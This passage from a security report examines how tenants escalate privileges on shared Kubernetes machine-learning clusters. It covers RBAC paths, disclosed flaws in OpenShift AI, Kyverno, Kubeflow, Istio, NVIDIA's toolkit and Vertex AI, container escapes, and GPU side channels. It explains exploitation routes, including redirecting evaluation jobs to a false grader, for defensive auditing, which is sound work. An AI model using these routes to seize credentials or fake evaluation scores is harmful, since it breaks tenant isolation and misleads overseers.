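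One of IBM's examples starts with a compromised pod whose service account can read the secrets in its namespace. One secret contains a credential for deploying workloads, and those workloads can run under a service account with administrative rights over the whole cluster. An attacker can therefore gain control of the cluster through permissions that don't individually look like they grant it.

IBM's other example is less convincing as described. In it, a pod's service account can create role bindings in its namespace, and IBM suggests that the account could bind itself to a more permissive role. Kubernetes would block this unless the account also had the "bind" permission for that role or already held every permission in it. An auditor should check for such conditions before assuming that an attacker could use a path in any graph.

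It is harder to draw conclusions when a tool finds no path. Bloodhound-Kube doesn't model network access in depth, and it leaves out some of the components that OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, adds to a cluster. A more basic difficulty is that controllers are ordinary programs that may create objects and bindings of their own, so a complete audit would have to predict what they will do. Harrison and colleagues noted a related problem in their restricted systems, where anyone can demonstrate a leak by listing the steps, but there is probably no equally short proof of safety that works in every case.

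Bloodhound-Kube graphs only the part of the cluster that its account can see. Running it with limited permissions shows what an attacker with that account would learn, but IBM says the fullest graph requires cluster-admin. A permanent auditing account with that role would be one of the best targets in the cluster. The tool also saves a copy of the raw objects it collects, which an organisation should guard as carefully as the account.

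### CVE-2025-10725: from a notebook to the whole cluster

In September 2025, Red Hat disclosed a flaw in OpenShift AI, its platform for building and serving models, that gave almost every identity a way to take full control of the cluster. The platform includes Kueue, open-source software that queues jobs until the cluster has room for them. Kueue's role for ordinary users includes permission to create jobs. Kueue's *Setup RBAC* shows an administrator how to bind the role to one team in that team's namespace. OpenShift AI instead bound it across the cluster to the built-in group of all authenticated identities.

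That group includes every logged-in user and every service account, so a data scientist's notebook had the permission too. According to Red Hat's bug report, an attacker with access to a notebook could create a job in a namespace reserved for the platform's own components and assign it a powerful service account. The job could copy that account's token, which the attacker could use to gain access to still more powerful accounts and eventually root access to the control plane's machines. Malicious code in a package installed in the notebook would have had the same access, so the attack did not require a malicious data scientist.

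In the example cluster, this one binding would give all five identities an edge to every service account in every namespace. Even the evaluator, who could reach no other identity in the earlier graph, would be a step or two from cluster-admin. An auditor who read only the role would have missed the problem, because the role granted permission to create jobs, which any user of a machine-learning cluster needs.

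Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* gives the flaw 9.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale but rates it "Important" on the company's own scale, one step below "Critical", because an attacker first needs an account, even if only a weak one. That requirement counts for little on a shared cluster, where access controls exist mainly to restrain people and programs that already have accounts, so administrators of such clusters would have done better to go by the 9.9 score. The lower rating makes sense for a server on the open internet, where most potential attackers have no account.

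There is no sign that anyone used the flaw before its disclosure. Three Red Hat employees found it. The company recorded their report on 19 September and made the flaw public on 29 September. The next day, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted no known exploitation in Red Hat's official record.

Red Hat first advised deleting the binding and granting job creation only to the users or groups that needed it, but the controller that installs the binding can put it back. At least one user of Open Data Hub, the open-source project behind OpenShift AI, tried to restrict the binding to a smaller group and found that the controller immediately restored the original. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Red Hat revised its advice on 6 October. Customers on version 2.16 could upgrade to 2.16.3 or remove Kueue if they didn't use it. For version 2.19 and later, Red Hat released updates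 and described a temporary workaround, in which an administrator first configures the controller not to change the binding and then assigns the binding to a group that doesn't exist. If somebody later created a group with that name, its members would get the permission. By December 2025, the official record also listed version 2.24 and releases of Open Data Hub before 3.0.0 as affected.

A few months later, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-10840* (2026) described a similar binding in another of its products, OpenShift Pipelines, which automates software builds and releases. The binding let every authenticated identity change the objects of Kueue and of cert-manager, a controller that manages encryption certificates. On clusters with that software, any user could delete other tenants' queued work or cause cert-manager to overwrite certificates. This flaw scored 7.1 and did not offer the same direct path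 to cluster-admin. Red Hat again warned that a controller might undo a manual repair, so an administrator who removes a dangerous binding should check later that it is still gone.

### The dispute over "nodes/proxy GET"

An auditor can also miss an edge because a permission's name is misleading. The kubelet on each node has an interface separate from the API server's. Monitoring programs use this interface to read measurements and logs, but it can also run commands inside the node's containers. For years, a single permission, nodes/proxy, covered nearly all of these uses. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* observes that a program that only needed to check a node's health required the same permission as one that ran arbitrary code.

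Administrators tried to limit the danger by granting monitoring programs only the "get" action, which normally means reading, and withholding "create", which running a command should require. In November 2025, a security researcher reported to the Kubernetes project that this did not work. Interactive commands use a type of connection that opens with a read request, which the kubelet authorised as "get". It then ran the command without checking for "create". A monitoring program with read-only permission could run commands in any pod, including system pods, on any node whose kubelet it could contact.

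In the graph, such a program has an edge to the service account of every pod on those nodes, regardless of namespace. If the program contacts the kubelet directly, its commands bypass admission control, and the API server's audit log records the permission check but not the command.

The researcher found 69 installation packages that mention the permission, including packages for widely used monitoring products. Some request it only if an administrator turns on an optional feature, so fewer than 69 create the risk by default. An attacker would also need to reach the kubelet over the network and either take over the monitoring program or steal its token.

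On 23 January 2026, the Kubernetes security team replied that the behaviour was intended and would not be listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky. But to require both "get" and "create", it would have to add special checks to the kubelet and the API server, and it considered such checks brittle and possibly incomplete. It preferred to give monitoring programs narrower permissions so they would no longer need nodes/proxy, and planned to make these permissions generally available in v1.36.

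The researcher disagreed and published the findings three days later. The best argument was that Kubernetes had already fixed the same fault in the API server's own permission for running commands, by making v1.35 always check for "create". The researcher also objected that narrower permissions would leave the faulty check in place, and that any program that needs to run commands through the kubelet would still require nodes/proxy. Another argument was that the API server refuses a command that the kubelet accepts, but the demonstration of this was weaker because it sent each a different type of request, and the kubelet also refuses the type that the API server refused.

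Both sides have since gotten some of what they wanted. Within days of the publication, the Kubernetes project strengthened its documentation, and *Kubelet authentication/authorization* now states that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission". The narrower permissions, on by default since v1.33, became generally available in v1.36 in April 2026. A monitoring program can now be given access to measurements or the list of pods without being able to run anything.

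However, to keep existing software working, the kubelet still accepts nodes/proxy if a program lacks the narrower permission. Upgrading a cluster therefore removes none of the old escalation paths. When it announced the change, the Kubernetes project attributed the problem to a mismatch between the type of connection and the permission check, and acknowledged that the default settings of dozens of widely used packages create this risk. It added only that it may eventually retire nodes/proxy for monitoring.

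The team's plan is a sound way to reduce the number of programs with this permission, and a hasty change to authorisation could have broken many clusters. But "working as intended" is a poor description of a check that lets a program with only read permission run commands, especially after the project had fixed the same fault elsewhere. Administrators can't wait for the disagreement to end before they find every identity with nodes/proxy, replace the permission with a narrower one where the software allows it, and block ordinary pods from contacting the kubelet. Until then, they should assume any monitoring program with "get" on nodes/proxy can run code across the cluster.

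## Controllers and cloud services that act for every tenant

Controllers carry out tenants' requests and often have rights in every namespace to serve every tenant. A tenant who can influence such a controller may therefore gain access that no binding grants the tenant. The controller is then a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file.

### Where the user's permissions drop out

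Suppose the administrator of the example cluster installs a controller for training runs. The controller adds a new type of object, the "training run", which specifies the program to start, the number of GPUs it needs and the secret that contains the dataset password. To save teams from copying secrets, the controller's developers let users give the secret's namespace as well as its name. The AI coding agent then starts an experiment.

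1. The agent creates a training run in the training namespace. The API server checks that the agent may create training runs there, but not whether it may read the secret, because authorisation ignores an object's contents.
2. The API server stores the training run.
3. The controller, which watches for new training runs in all namespaces, reads it.
4. The controller requests the secret under its own service account. The API server checks the controller's rights, which cover secrets in every namespace, and returns the secret.
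5. The controller creates the pods and gives them the password.

If the training run names a secret in the evaluation namespace, the agent's pods receive the evaluator's password, although the agent has no permissions there. Let *u* be the user, *c* the controller, *n* the namespace of the request and *m* the namespace of the secret. The API server has verified that:

Allowed(*u*, create, training run, *n*) and Allowed(*c*, read, secret, *m*)

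To keep the tenants apart, something would also have to verify that:

Allowed(*u*, read, secret, *m*)

The controller usually can't do this itself. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that controllers typically have no way to see who made a request.

Kubernetes avoids the problem in its own controllers by letting a pod use only the secrets in its own namespace. This means *m* always equals *n*, and anyone who can create pods in a namespace can already read its secrets. But many developers dislike copying a secret into every namespace, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the people who write additional controllers often put convenience first.

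### What a machine-learning platform installs

A platform that serves several teams may have half a dozen or more such controllers. The rights below are typical but vary by product and version.

| Software | What it does for users | Rights it typically needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook controller | Starts notebooks and gives each a web address | Create pods, storage claims and network routes in every user's namespace |
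| Pipeline controller | Runs a series of jobs in order | Create pods in every team's namespace and choose their service accounts |
| Job queue | Holds jobs until the cluster has room | Read and change jobs in every namespace; read nodes |
| GPU driver software | Makes GPUs available to pods | Run pods with nearly full access to each GPU machine; label nodes |
| Policy engine | Checks or alters objects during admission control | Read submitted objects; look up others; change its own connection to the API server |
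| Traffic router | Directs network requests to the right service | Read routing rules, and often certificates, in every namespace |

Storage drivers also belong on this list, and one of them played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

Installing a controller can also change users' rights. Kubernetes lets new software add permissions to built-in roles such as "edit", so that people who already have the role can use the new object types immediately. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18951* describes how this contributed to a vulnerability in OpenShift AI. The package for a training controller gave the "edit" role the right to manage training jobs, and a separate flaw let those jobs contain arbitrary pod settings. Together, the new right and the flaw could let anyone with "edit" in one namespace gain higher privileges. An auditor who compared the cluster's bindings before and after the installation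 would have seen no change for these users.

A pipeline controller can also give tenants rights they should not have through the service accounts it assigns. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18620* reports that a tenant of Data Science Pipelines could name a more privileged service account when starting a run, and the software did not properly check whether the tenant was allowed to use it. The tenant's containers then ran with that account's rights, which could expose secrets and let the tenant run commands in other users' pods.

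### How common the flaw is

Security researchers first worried that controllers had more rights than they needed. *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, which Yang and colleagues presented at the computer-security conference CCS in 2023, showed how an attacker who had broken into a third-party application could use its excessive permissions to take control of the cluster. Other researchers later built EPScan, a tool that trims such permissions automatically.

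Chen and colleagues, who recount this history, argue that trimming a controller's permissions is not enough. A controller that copies secrets between namespaces must be able to read them, however narrow its role. The attacker in their scenario also doesn't need to break into the controller, because any tenant can direct it by creating an object in the tenant's own namespace.

Their study covers Kubernetes "operators", controllers that each manage a particular application. They define a cross-namespace reference vulnerability as a mismatch between the declared scope of an object type and the scope of what the controller does with it. In one form, a tenant's object refers to something in another namespace, as in the training-run example. In the other, the object leads the controller to read or change something that belongs to no namespace. For example, a controller might respond to each new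 application by creating a cluster-wide binding for a service account in the tenant's namespace. The tenant could then start a pod under that account and use its rights across the cluster.

To find such flaws, the researchers searched GitHub for operators written in Go and kept the 2,268 they could compile. For each one, an analysis program listed the object types a tenant could create within a namespace, then followed data from those objects through the operator's code. The program flagged the operator if the data could determine another object's namespace or reach a cluster-wide object. It ignored the field that records the tenant's own namespace, since a tenant can't create objects outside it.

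The program flagged 317 operators, or about 14% of those examined. Of all the operators examined, about 6.3% had only the first form of the flaw, 5.4% only the second and 2.3% both. In 97 operators, a tenant's input could affect which secret the operator read, and in 33 it could affect the creation of a cluster-wide binding. By the time the paper was submitted, developers had confirmed eight vulnerabilities, and seven had received or were about to receive numbers in the public catalogue. Red Hat and Nvidia were among the affected vendors.

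The 14% figure is only a rough guide to the danger. The researchers checked 55 of the flagged operators and found five false positives, so the program was usually right about the code. But the most common action on a cluster-wide object was reading a namespace's description, which reveals little, and an operator may read a secret without ever passing it to the tenant. A GitHub search also finds many projects that hardly anyone runs.

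Even a much lower rate would matter on a platform with several controllers, though. If each of six controllers had an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. At 14% each, it would be about 60%.

### Kyverno, a policy engine that let tenants read each other's data

Kyverno is a popular open-source policy engine that administrators use to keep tenants apart, so a tenant who can misuse it could weaken that separation. *Achieving Secure, Scalable Multi-Tenancy in Kubernetes with Kyverno and Advanced Namespace Management* (Subudhi, Paul and Spahr, 2026) describes how the bank Capital One used Kyverno to impose quotas and block network traffic by default as it moved more than 120 development teams onto shared clusters.

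Admission policies often need information that isn't in the object under review. For example, a policy that permits only approved container images may look up the list through the API server. Kyverno lets tenants write policies for their own namespaces, and until January 2026 it performed those policies' lookups under its own identity without checking that they stayed in the tenant's namespace, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026). The flaw also let tenants make changes, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-22039* gives the example of a tenant creating a policy for the whole cluster.

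Many tenants could write such policies without anyone having decided to let them, because Kyverno adds that right to the built-in "admin" role. *Kyverno Security Advisory* (2026), by Nirmata, the company that created Kyverno, notes that the default installation can't read secrets, but that organisations often grant Kyverno more access.

The January fix checked the address of each lookup. In April, GitLab's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026) reported that a second kind of lookup, for configuration objects called ConfigMaps, still accepted any namespace. Another advisory that month described how tenants could use Kyverno to reach other internal services and steal passwords or cloud credentials.

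Cohen, a researcher at the security company Akamai, then found that the January check was faulty. It searched the whole address, including a part that the API server ignores, for a namespace that the tenant was allowed to use. A tenant could put the permitted namespace in that part and direct the request elsewhere. In a test, Cohen read a ConfigMap in the namespace that contains the cluster's core components, although the API server had confirmed that the test user had no permission to read it. Kyverno returned the data in the message it sends when it refuses a request.

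This flaw, GHSA-pcx2-xcq4-65vf, received the maximum severity score of 10. In Akamai's data, 4% of enterprise networks had vulnerable versions. Version 1.19.2 fixed the problem. The score seems high for a default installation, where the tenant could not have read secrets this way, but reasonable where administrators had given Kyverno permission to read them. ConfigMaps can also be sensitive, since people sometimes store passwords in them by mistake.

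The sequence of fixes is more worrying than any one flaw because each fix added a check to one route but left Kyverno's broad rights unchanged. Some of those rights are hard to remove. Kyverno can change the settings that determine which outside programs the API server consults, and GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kyverno/Kyverno package* says that anyone who steals Kyverno's token can use this ability to take over the cluster.

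### Kubeflow, Istio and Traefik

*Breaking Multi-Tenancy in Kubernetes Over and Over* (Lehawany and Nobis, 2026) describes three cases of related weaknesses in software that directs network traffic. The two researchers, from the German security company ERNW, assumed that administrators had already set up RBAC, network policies and pod restrictions correctly. They also presented the cases at the Troopers and Black Hat security conferences. *From Black Hat USA 2026 to ERNW Whitepaper 78* (Lorin and Sven, 2026) reports that they gained cluster-admin in one attack they demonstrated at Black Hat.

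The first case concerned Kubeflow, an open-source machine-learning platform that gives each user profile its own namespace for notebooks and pipelines. All the profiles share one gateway, through which users' browsers reach the platform. By default, a notebook's service account could create routing rules in its own namespace, but such a rule could apply to the shared gateway and so affect every user's requests.

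Lehawany and Nobis used a notebook to redirect requests for the small icon that the Kubeflow dashboard shows in a browser tab. Browsers sent users' login credentials with these requests, which gave the researchers access to the users' accounts. A default rule blocked people who weren't members of the attacker's namespace, but a namespace's owner can add members by email pattern, so an attacker could add everyone at the company at once. An attacker who wasn't the owner could steal the owner's credentials first.

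If the example cluster ran Kubeflow, malicious code in a researcher's notebook could have taken over the evaluator's and administrator's Kubeflow accounts. The researchers confirmed the attack on Kubeflow's official version 1.9.1 and found the same permission in packages from nine other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. NVD's *CVE-2026-47237 Detail* (2026) lists 26.03-rc.1 as the first fixed version. The fix removes users' routing permission. In August 2026, Kubeflow was still working on a second weakness, in which an attacker persuades a victim to open a malicious notebook.

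The second case was in Istio, the service mesh that Kubeflow uses for its gateway. A service mesh routes and encrypts traffic between the services in a cluster. A tenant could create a routing rule in one namespace for a service in another, and Istio would apply it to the whole mesh. If the example cluster allowed this, a tenant in the training namespace could redirect the evaluation jobs' answers to a false grader, which could return any score. The evaluation jobs would accept the false grader as the real one despite Istio's encryption. The tenant would find it harder to pass altered answers on to the real grader, because Istio would identify the tenant's service as the sender.

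Istio's maintainers regard this as expected behaviour. In a March 2026 bulletin, they explain that the routing rules predate RBAC for namespaces, that changing them would break existing clusters, and that their wide effect spares administrators from approving each address (Istio, 2026). They recommend that clusters with several tenants move to the newer Gateway API. But an administrator who sees a permission limited to one namespace can hardly be expected to know that it covers the traffic of all the others, and Istio could have made the default safer for new installations without breaking existing ones.

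Traefik, which routes requests from outside the cluster, had such a flaw despite a restriction meant to prevent it. By default, Traefik's own object types can't refer to objects in other namespaces. But Traefik also reads instructions from annotations, which are free-form notes attached to standard Kubernetes objects, and it did not apply the restriction to them. A tenant could attach another tenant's routing rule to their own service and receive the access token that the rule adds to each request. Traefik's developers updated its security documentation and planned to address the problem in a later release. Lehawany and Nobis warn that flaws of this kind are hard to find because Kubernetes does not define what an annotation may contain.

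### The same problem in managed cloud services

Developers who rent a machine-learning platform don't have to install these controllers, but the provider runs similar software for them. On Google Cloud, this software acts through "service agents", accounts that Google creates and manages in each customer's project. Customers can easily overlook these accounts.

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways to misuse service agents in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. One affected clusters for Ray, a library that spreads computing work over many machines. A user with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine, and then obtain the service agent's token. With the token, the user could read and change data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The service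 agent's role also included the right to obtain tokens for other accounts, but Google had restricted this token to prevent that.

The other way was through Agent Engine, which runs customers' AI agents. Anyone allowed to update an agent could add code that retrieved its service agent's token, and then use the token to read chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's buckets. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that both services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team.

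That reply is defensible for Agent Engine, because people who can change a program can normally use its rights, just as anyone who creates a pod can use the pod's service account. A custom account with fewer rights would limit the damage. The reply is much less convincing for Ray, where a role called "Viewer" let people change data.

*Double Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, examined what could happen if an organisation deployed a malicious agent on Agent Engine by mistake. It found that the default service agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The service agent could also download restricted container images belonging to Google, though Google confirmed that it couldn't alter the ones in production. The agent's token was also valid for Gmail and Google Drive, but by default the service agent lacked the permissions to open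 anything there.

After Unit 42's report, which became public in March 2026, Google documented more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account. This works only for customers who know they need to do it. Giving new agents no access to storage until somebody grants it would protect other customers too, though some first attempts would fail.

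To run something under a service account in Google Cloud, a user normally needs the "actAs" permission for that account, but each service has to enforce this check. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Eventarc PE to Service Agent with Pipelines* describes a flaw in Eventarc, which passes messages between cloud services. Users without the permission could set up a message pipeline under any service account in the project and steal the account's token.

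### What each remedy leaves open

The simplest remedy is to stop controllers from following references into other namespaces, which Chen and colleagues recommend wherever possible. If a controller must work across namespaces, they suggest that it take its instructions from cluster-wide objects, which ordinary tenants can't create. Somebody then has to copy shared secrets and keep the copies up to date, which is tedious but much easier than proving that a controller handles every reference safely.

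A controller could instead act with the user's identity, so that the API server would check the user's rights at every step. This would remove the controller's extra authority, but the controller would first need a trustworthy record of who made the request. It would also need permission to impersonate its users, and if that permission covered every user, anyone who took over the controller could act as the administrator. It is also unclear whose rights should apply when a long training run needs new pods after the person who started it has left the company.

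More practically, the controller can use a service account in the tenant's namespace. A pipeline for the training team would then have only the rights of a training account, no matter who started it. The controller must still prevent users from choosing an account with more rights, the check that failed in Data Science Pipelines. This remedy does little for organisations that give their pipelines or AI agents administrative rights.

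Checking the user's rights during admission control is probably the best option for a controller that must follow references between namespaces. At that stage, the API server still has both the user's identity and the object's contents. An admission module could read the secret's name from a training run and check whether the user is allowed to read that secret before the controller acts on the run. But the module has to recognise every field that can contain a reference, and Kyverno's developers missed one. The user may also lose the permission later, while the controller continues to use the secret.

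In the Gateway API, a rule in one namespace can send traffic to a service in another only if somebody has created an object in the second namespace that allows it. This lets the tenant who owns the service decide whether other tenants can use it.

An organisation can also run a separate controller for each tenant, with rights only in that tenant's namespaces. Lehawany and Nobis note that the developers of Envoy Gateway, another traffic router, recommend this. A tenant who tricks the controller then gains access only to their own data, so the method also protects against undiscovered flaws. But every tenant adds another controller to run and update. The method also doesn't suit GPU drivers, which manage whole machines, or a policy engine whose purpose is to apply the same rules to everyone.

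Finally, administrators can restrict what a controller sends to the API server. KubeFence, described earlier, generates these limits from an application's installation templates. Cesarano and Natella compared it with RBAC by counting how many of the 4,882 settings in the Kubernetes interface each could block without disrupting the application.

| Application | Blocked by RBAC | Blocked by KubeFence |
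|---|---|---|
| MLflow (tracks machine-learning experiments) | 79.5% | 98.9% |
| Nginx (web server) | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| RabbitMQ (passes messages) | 75.3% | 96.4% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 59.5% | 96.5% |
| SonarQube (checks code) | 20.7% | 97.8% |

The average gain was 35 percentage points. MLflow's gain was among the smallest, because it needs few types of object and RBAC can already block the rest. The count also gives all settings equal weight, although a few, such as those that give a pod access to the node, are far more dangerous than most.

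KubeFence would do little against the flaws in this section. When a controller reads the wrong tenant's secret, the request has no unusual settings to block. KubeFence also decrypts and inspects every request before it reaches the API server, which accepts connections only from KubeFence. Anyone who took control of KubeFence could see the credentials that other users and programs send, so an organisation that installs it has another highly privileged component to protect.

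## What lies beneath the permission system: kernels, nodes, GPUs and networks

The permission table controls requests to the API server. A running pod can affect other tenants without such a request, through the machine, GPU or network it shares with them. A program that takes control of a node can use the rights of every pod on it, even if every role and binding is correct.

### One kernel for every container on a node

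A container is a set of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux hides other containers' files and processes from it and limits which kernel operations it can use. Linux divides the powers of root, the superuser, into about 40 "capabilities", such as configuring the network, and a container normally gets only some of them. A filter can block particular system calls, which are programs' requests to the kernel. SELinux, a security module, can block some actions even for root.

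The same kernel enforces these limits for every container on the node, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may escape all of them at once. The Kubernetes documentation therefore describes containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines, which have their own kernels.

Suppose the scheduler places one of the AI coding agent's pods on the same node as a pod that runs the deployment pipeline. RBAC doesn't let the agent use the pipeline's service account. But if the agent's code becomes root on the node, it can read the pipeline's token, the secrets and data in the other pods, and the kubelet's credentials. In the graph of escalation paths, the agent gains an edge to every service account with a pod on that node. An auditor can't find these edges from roles and bindings alone, and they change whenever the scheduler places a pod somewhere new.

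The kubelet's credentials are usually limited to objects related to its own node, so another pod's credentials may be more useful to an attacker. *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers escaped from a container, took over the service account of an overprivileged controller on the same node, and used it to create pods on other nodes. Monitoring, storage and network software often runs a pod on every node. If its service account has broad rights, an attacker can obtain them from any node.

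### Pods with access to the machine

Some pods can control their node without exploiting any flaw. A privileged pod has every Linux capability and direct access to the node's devices. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* warns that such pods "disable most security mechanisms". A pod can also mount a directory from the node's disk. Kyverno provides a policy against such mounts because they can expose shared data or let the pod gain privileges.

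Machine-learning clusters can't easily do without such pods. Software that installs a GPU driver has to load code into the node's kernel. A storage plugin has to attach a volume to the node and mount it where the kubelet can make it available to a pod. Administrators therefore have to trust this software almost as much as they trust the kernel.

The Pod Security Standards define three profiles that limit which pods a namespace accepts. An administrator chooses a profile by labelling the namespace, and an admission module rejects pods that break the profile's rules. Giant Swarm's *Security policy enforcement* lists the limits on capabilities.

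| Profile | Privileged mode and the node's disk | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Allowed | No limit |
| Baseline | Forbidden | About 14 allowed |
| Restricted | Forbidden; only certain types of storage allowed | All removed; one may be added back |

The Restricted policy is meant for security-critical applications and less trusted users, and it breaks some software, according to the Kubernetes documentation. It would be a sensible default for the coding agent, though a few research containers built to run as root would need changes.

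The driver and storage pods need the Privileged profile, so the administrator has to exempt their namespaces. Anyone who can create a pod in an exempt namespace can become root on a node, even if their role permits nothing else. The administrator should therefore restrict who can start jobs in these namespaces more tightly than in the tenants' own. The OpenShift AI flaw described earlier removed this protection by letting every logged-in user create jobs in any namespace.

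### The flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit

CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the software that connects containers to GPUs, let an ordinary GPU pod take over its node. The security company Wiz reported it through a hacking competition in Berlin in May 2025 and describes it in *NVIDIAScape*.

When a GPU container starts, NVIDIA's container toolkit runs a helper program as root on the node, outside the container, to make the driver available. In vulnerable versions, the helper inherited settings from the container's image, the package from which the container starts. Some of these settings determine which code a program loads, so someone who prepared a malicious image could make the helper run their code as root on the node.

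The helper was a confused deputy, because it used its own rights to follow instructions from the image. The Pod Security Standards would not have prevented this, since they restrict a pod's settings and don't examine its image's contents. An attacker who could persuade a researcher to run the image didn't need an account on the cluster.

The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July 2025. Three days later, CISA noted in the official MITRE record that there was no known exploitation. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before, and concluded that services shared by several customers need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation.

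Flaws in other container software can have the same effect. CNCF (2025) described three in runc, the program that starts containers on many clusters. These flaws let a container with specially chosen storage settings write to protected kernel files, and an attacker could use that access to escape to the node.

### Are containers still a security boundary?

In spring 2026, researchers disclosed a series of Linux kernel flaws that let ordinary programs become root. The first, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), let a program alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it was only supposed to read. Red Hat counted four major flaws of this general kind in about 14 days. E2B, which sells sandboxes for running untrusted code, notes that containers on a node share these in-memory copies. A change by one tenant can therefore affect others, while the file on disk still looks normal.

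In July, Nebula Security disclosed GhostLock, a kernel flaw that had been in Linux since 2011. It let any logged-in user take control of an unpatched machine in about five seconds, and attackers could also use it to escape from containers. Nebula said its exploit worked 97% of the time, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*. A fix had existed since April, but several long-term support versions of the kernel still lacked it in early July.

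Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-powered security tools, concluded that "Containers are no longer a security boundary." As Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports, it counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026 and warned that Linux distributions were slow to ship fixes. Other counts show a similar surge:

- In July, the kernel team published 432 vulnerabilities in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026).
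- The number fixed in each kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 with Linux 7.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

These figures reflect how hard people are looking for flaws more than how dangerous the flaws are. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* calls the team that assigns vulnerability numbers "overly cautious", because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable. It also says that many numbered flaws don't matter on a given system, which uses only a small part of the kernel's code. According to LWN, the team assigns numbers only to fixes for bugs that might pose a security risk. AI tools have driven much of the increase, and Tom's Hardware notes that many of their findings are low-priority bugs in obscure drivers. A GPU node would never load most of those drivers.

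Tests of particular exploits are more informative than the counts. Red Hat tried Fragnesia, one of the spring flaws, on an OpenShift cluster with a vulnerable kernel. The attack failed from a standard pod and from one that ran as root. It also failed from a privileged pod with no system-call filter, because SELinux blocked a step it needed. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) separately tested Copy Fail and found that the attack could not gain root on the node from "rootless" containers, whose root user is an ordinary user on the node.

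Red Hat was testing its own product. Its result for the privileged pod is less reassuring than it sounds, because such a pod can usually reach the node's disks directly, so an attacker has little need for a kernel flaw. The other two results are good evidence that extra layers can stop a particular exploit, but the next exploit may not need the step that SELinux blocked. GhostLock, for example, used only system calls that ordinary programs make all the time.

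The blog post *Do Containers Still Contain?* argues that the larger change is in how much effort an attack takes. Writing a container escape used to take a skilled person a long time, which limited how often anyone used one. Language models can now do much of that work, so it matters more how quickly operators patch each node after a flaw is disclosed. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, responded in September by moving to a two-week update cycle, as Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports. Operators of machine-learning clusters may find it hard to keep up, because updating a kernel normally means restarting the node, which can interrupt a large training job.

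Depthfirst's claim is therefore too strong for a well-maintained cluster shared by colleagues, but about right for code that an organisation should presume to be malicious. Such code can keep trying exploits until one works.

### What each way of sharing a GPU isolates

Pods can also share a GPU in several ways. The simplest is time-slicing, in which programs take turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at once by combining them into one shared process on the GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into partitions, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. *Flex-MIG* (2025) reports a maximum of seven partitions on an A100 GPU. An administrator can instead assign each pod a whole GPU.

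| Method | Memory | Faults | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Programs can't normally read each other's memory, but draw on the same supply | A crash normally stops only one program | Programs wait for each other |
| MPS | Separated on GPUs since the Volta generation, but with a shared cache | One serious fault can stop every program | Programs compete for cache and memory |
| MIG | Separate memory and cache | Separate | Mostly separate |
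| Whole GPU | Nothing shared on the GPU | Separate | No competition on the GPU |

MPS is the riskiest of these for tenants who don't trust each other. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls it unsuitable for sharing between users, because a fatal error in one program also ends the others running at the time. In the example cluster, a faulty experiment by the coding agent could stop an evaluation on the same GPU, even if the agent had no permissions in the evaluation namespace. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) presents a way to confine some of these faults to one program and recover quickly from others. This would make MPS more reliable, but the programs would still share a cache.

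Shared hardware also allows side-channel attacks, in which one program learns about another from effects such as small delays. Researchers showed in 2020 that switching between programs on a time-sliced GPU could reveal secrets about a neural network. MIG removes many of these signals, but not all. *PAGE404* (2026) presents an attack on GPU isolation that uses the hardware's movement of memory pages. It also cites two earlier attacks on MIG, one from 2023 that used the hardware that translates memory addresses and one from 2026 that used the partitioned cache.

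These attacks take a lot of skill, and a tenant who wants a colleague's model would usually find an open storage folder first. Time-slicing is good enough for most notebooks within one team. MIG is better for separate teams with small models, since it also prevents one team's crash from affecting another. It doesn't help with large training jobs, which fill whole GPUs. Even giving a team a whole GPU doesn't protect it from an attack on the node, as the flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit showed.

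### Two side doors in the network

A pod may also obtain credentials from outside Kubernetes. Cloud providers run a metadata service, which each rented machine can contact at an internal address for information about itself. The service also issues temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account, because software on the node needs them to download container images or attach storage.

The cloud metadata service typically identifies the machine a request comes from, not the program that sent it, so any pod can obtain its node's credentials unless an administrator has blocked access. These requests don't pass through the Kubernetes API server, so RBAC can't stop them. If the node's cloud account can read every storage bucket, so can any pod on the node, even one whose own service account has no permissions.

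An administrator can block pods from contacting the metadata service and give each workload its own cloud identity. Pods that share the node's network, as some drivers do, may still reach the service, so the administrator should also limit the node's account to the permissions the node needs.

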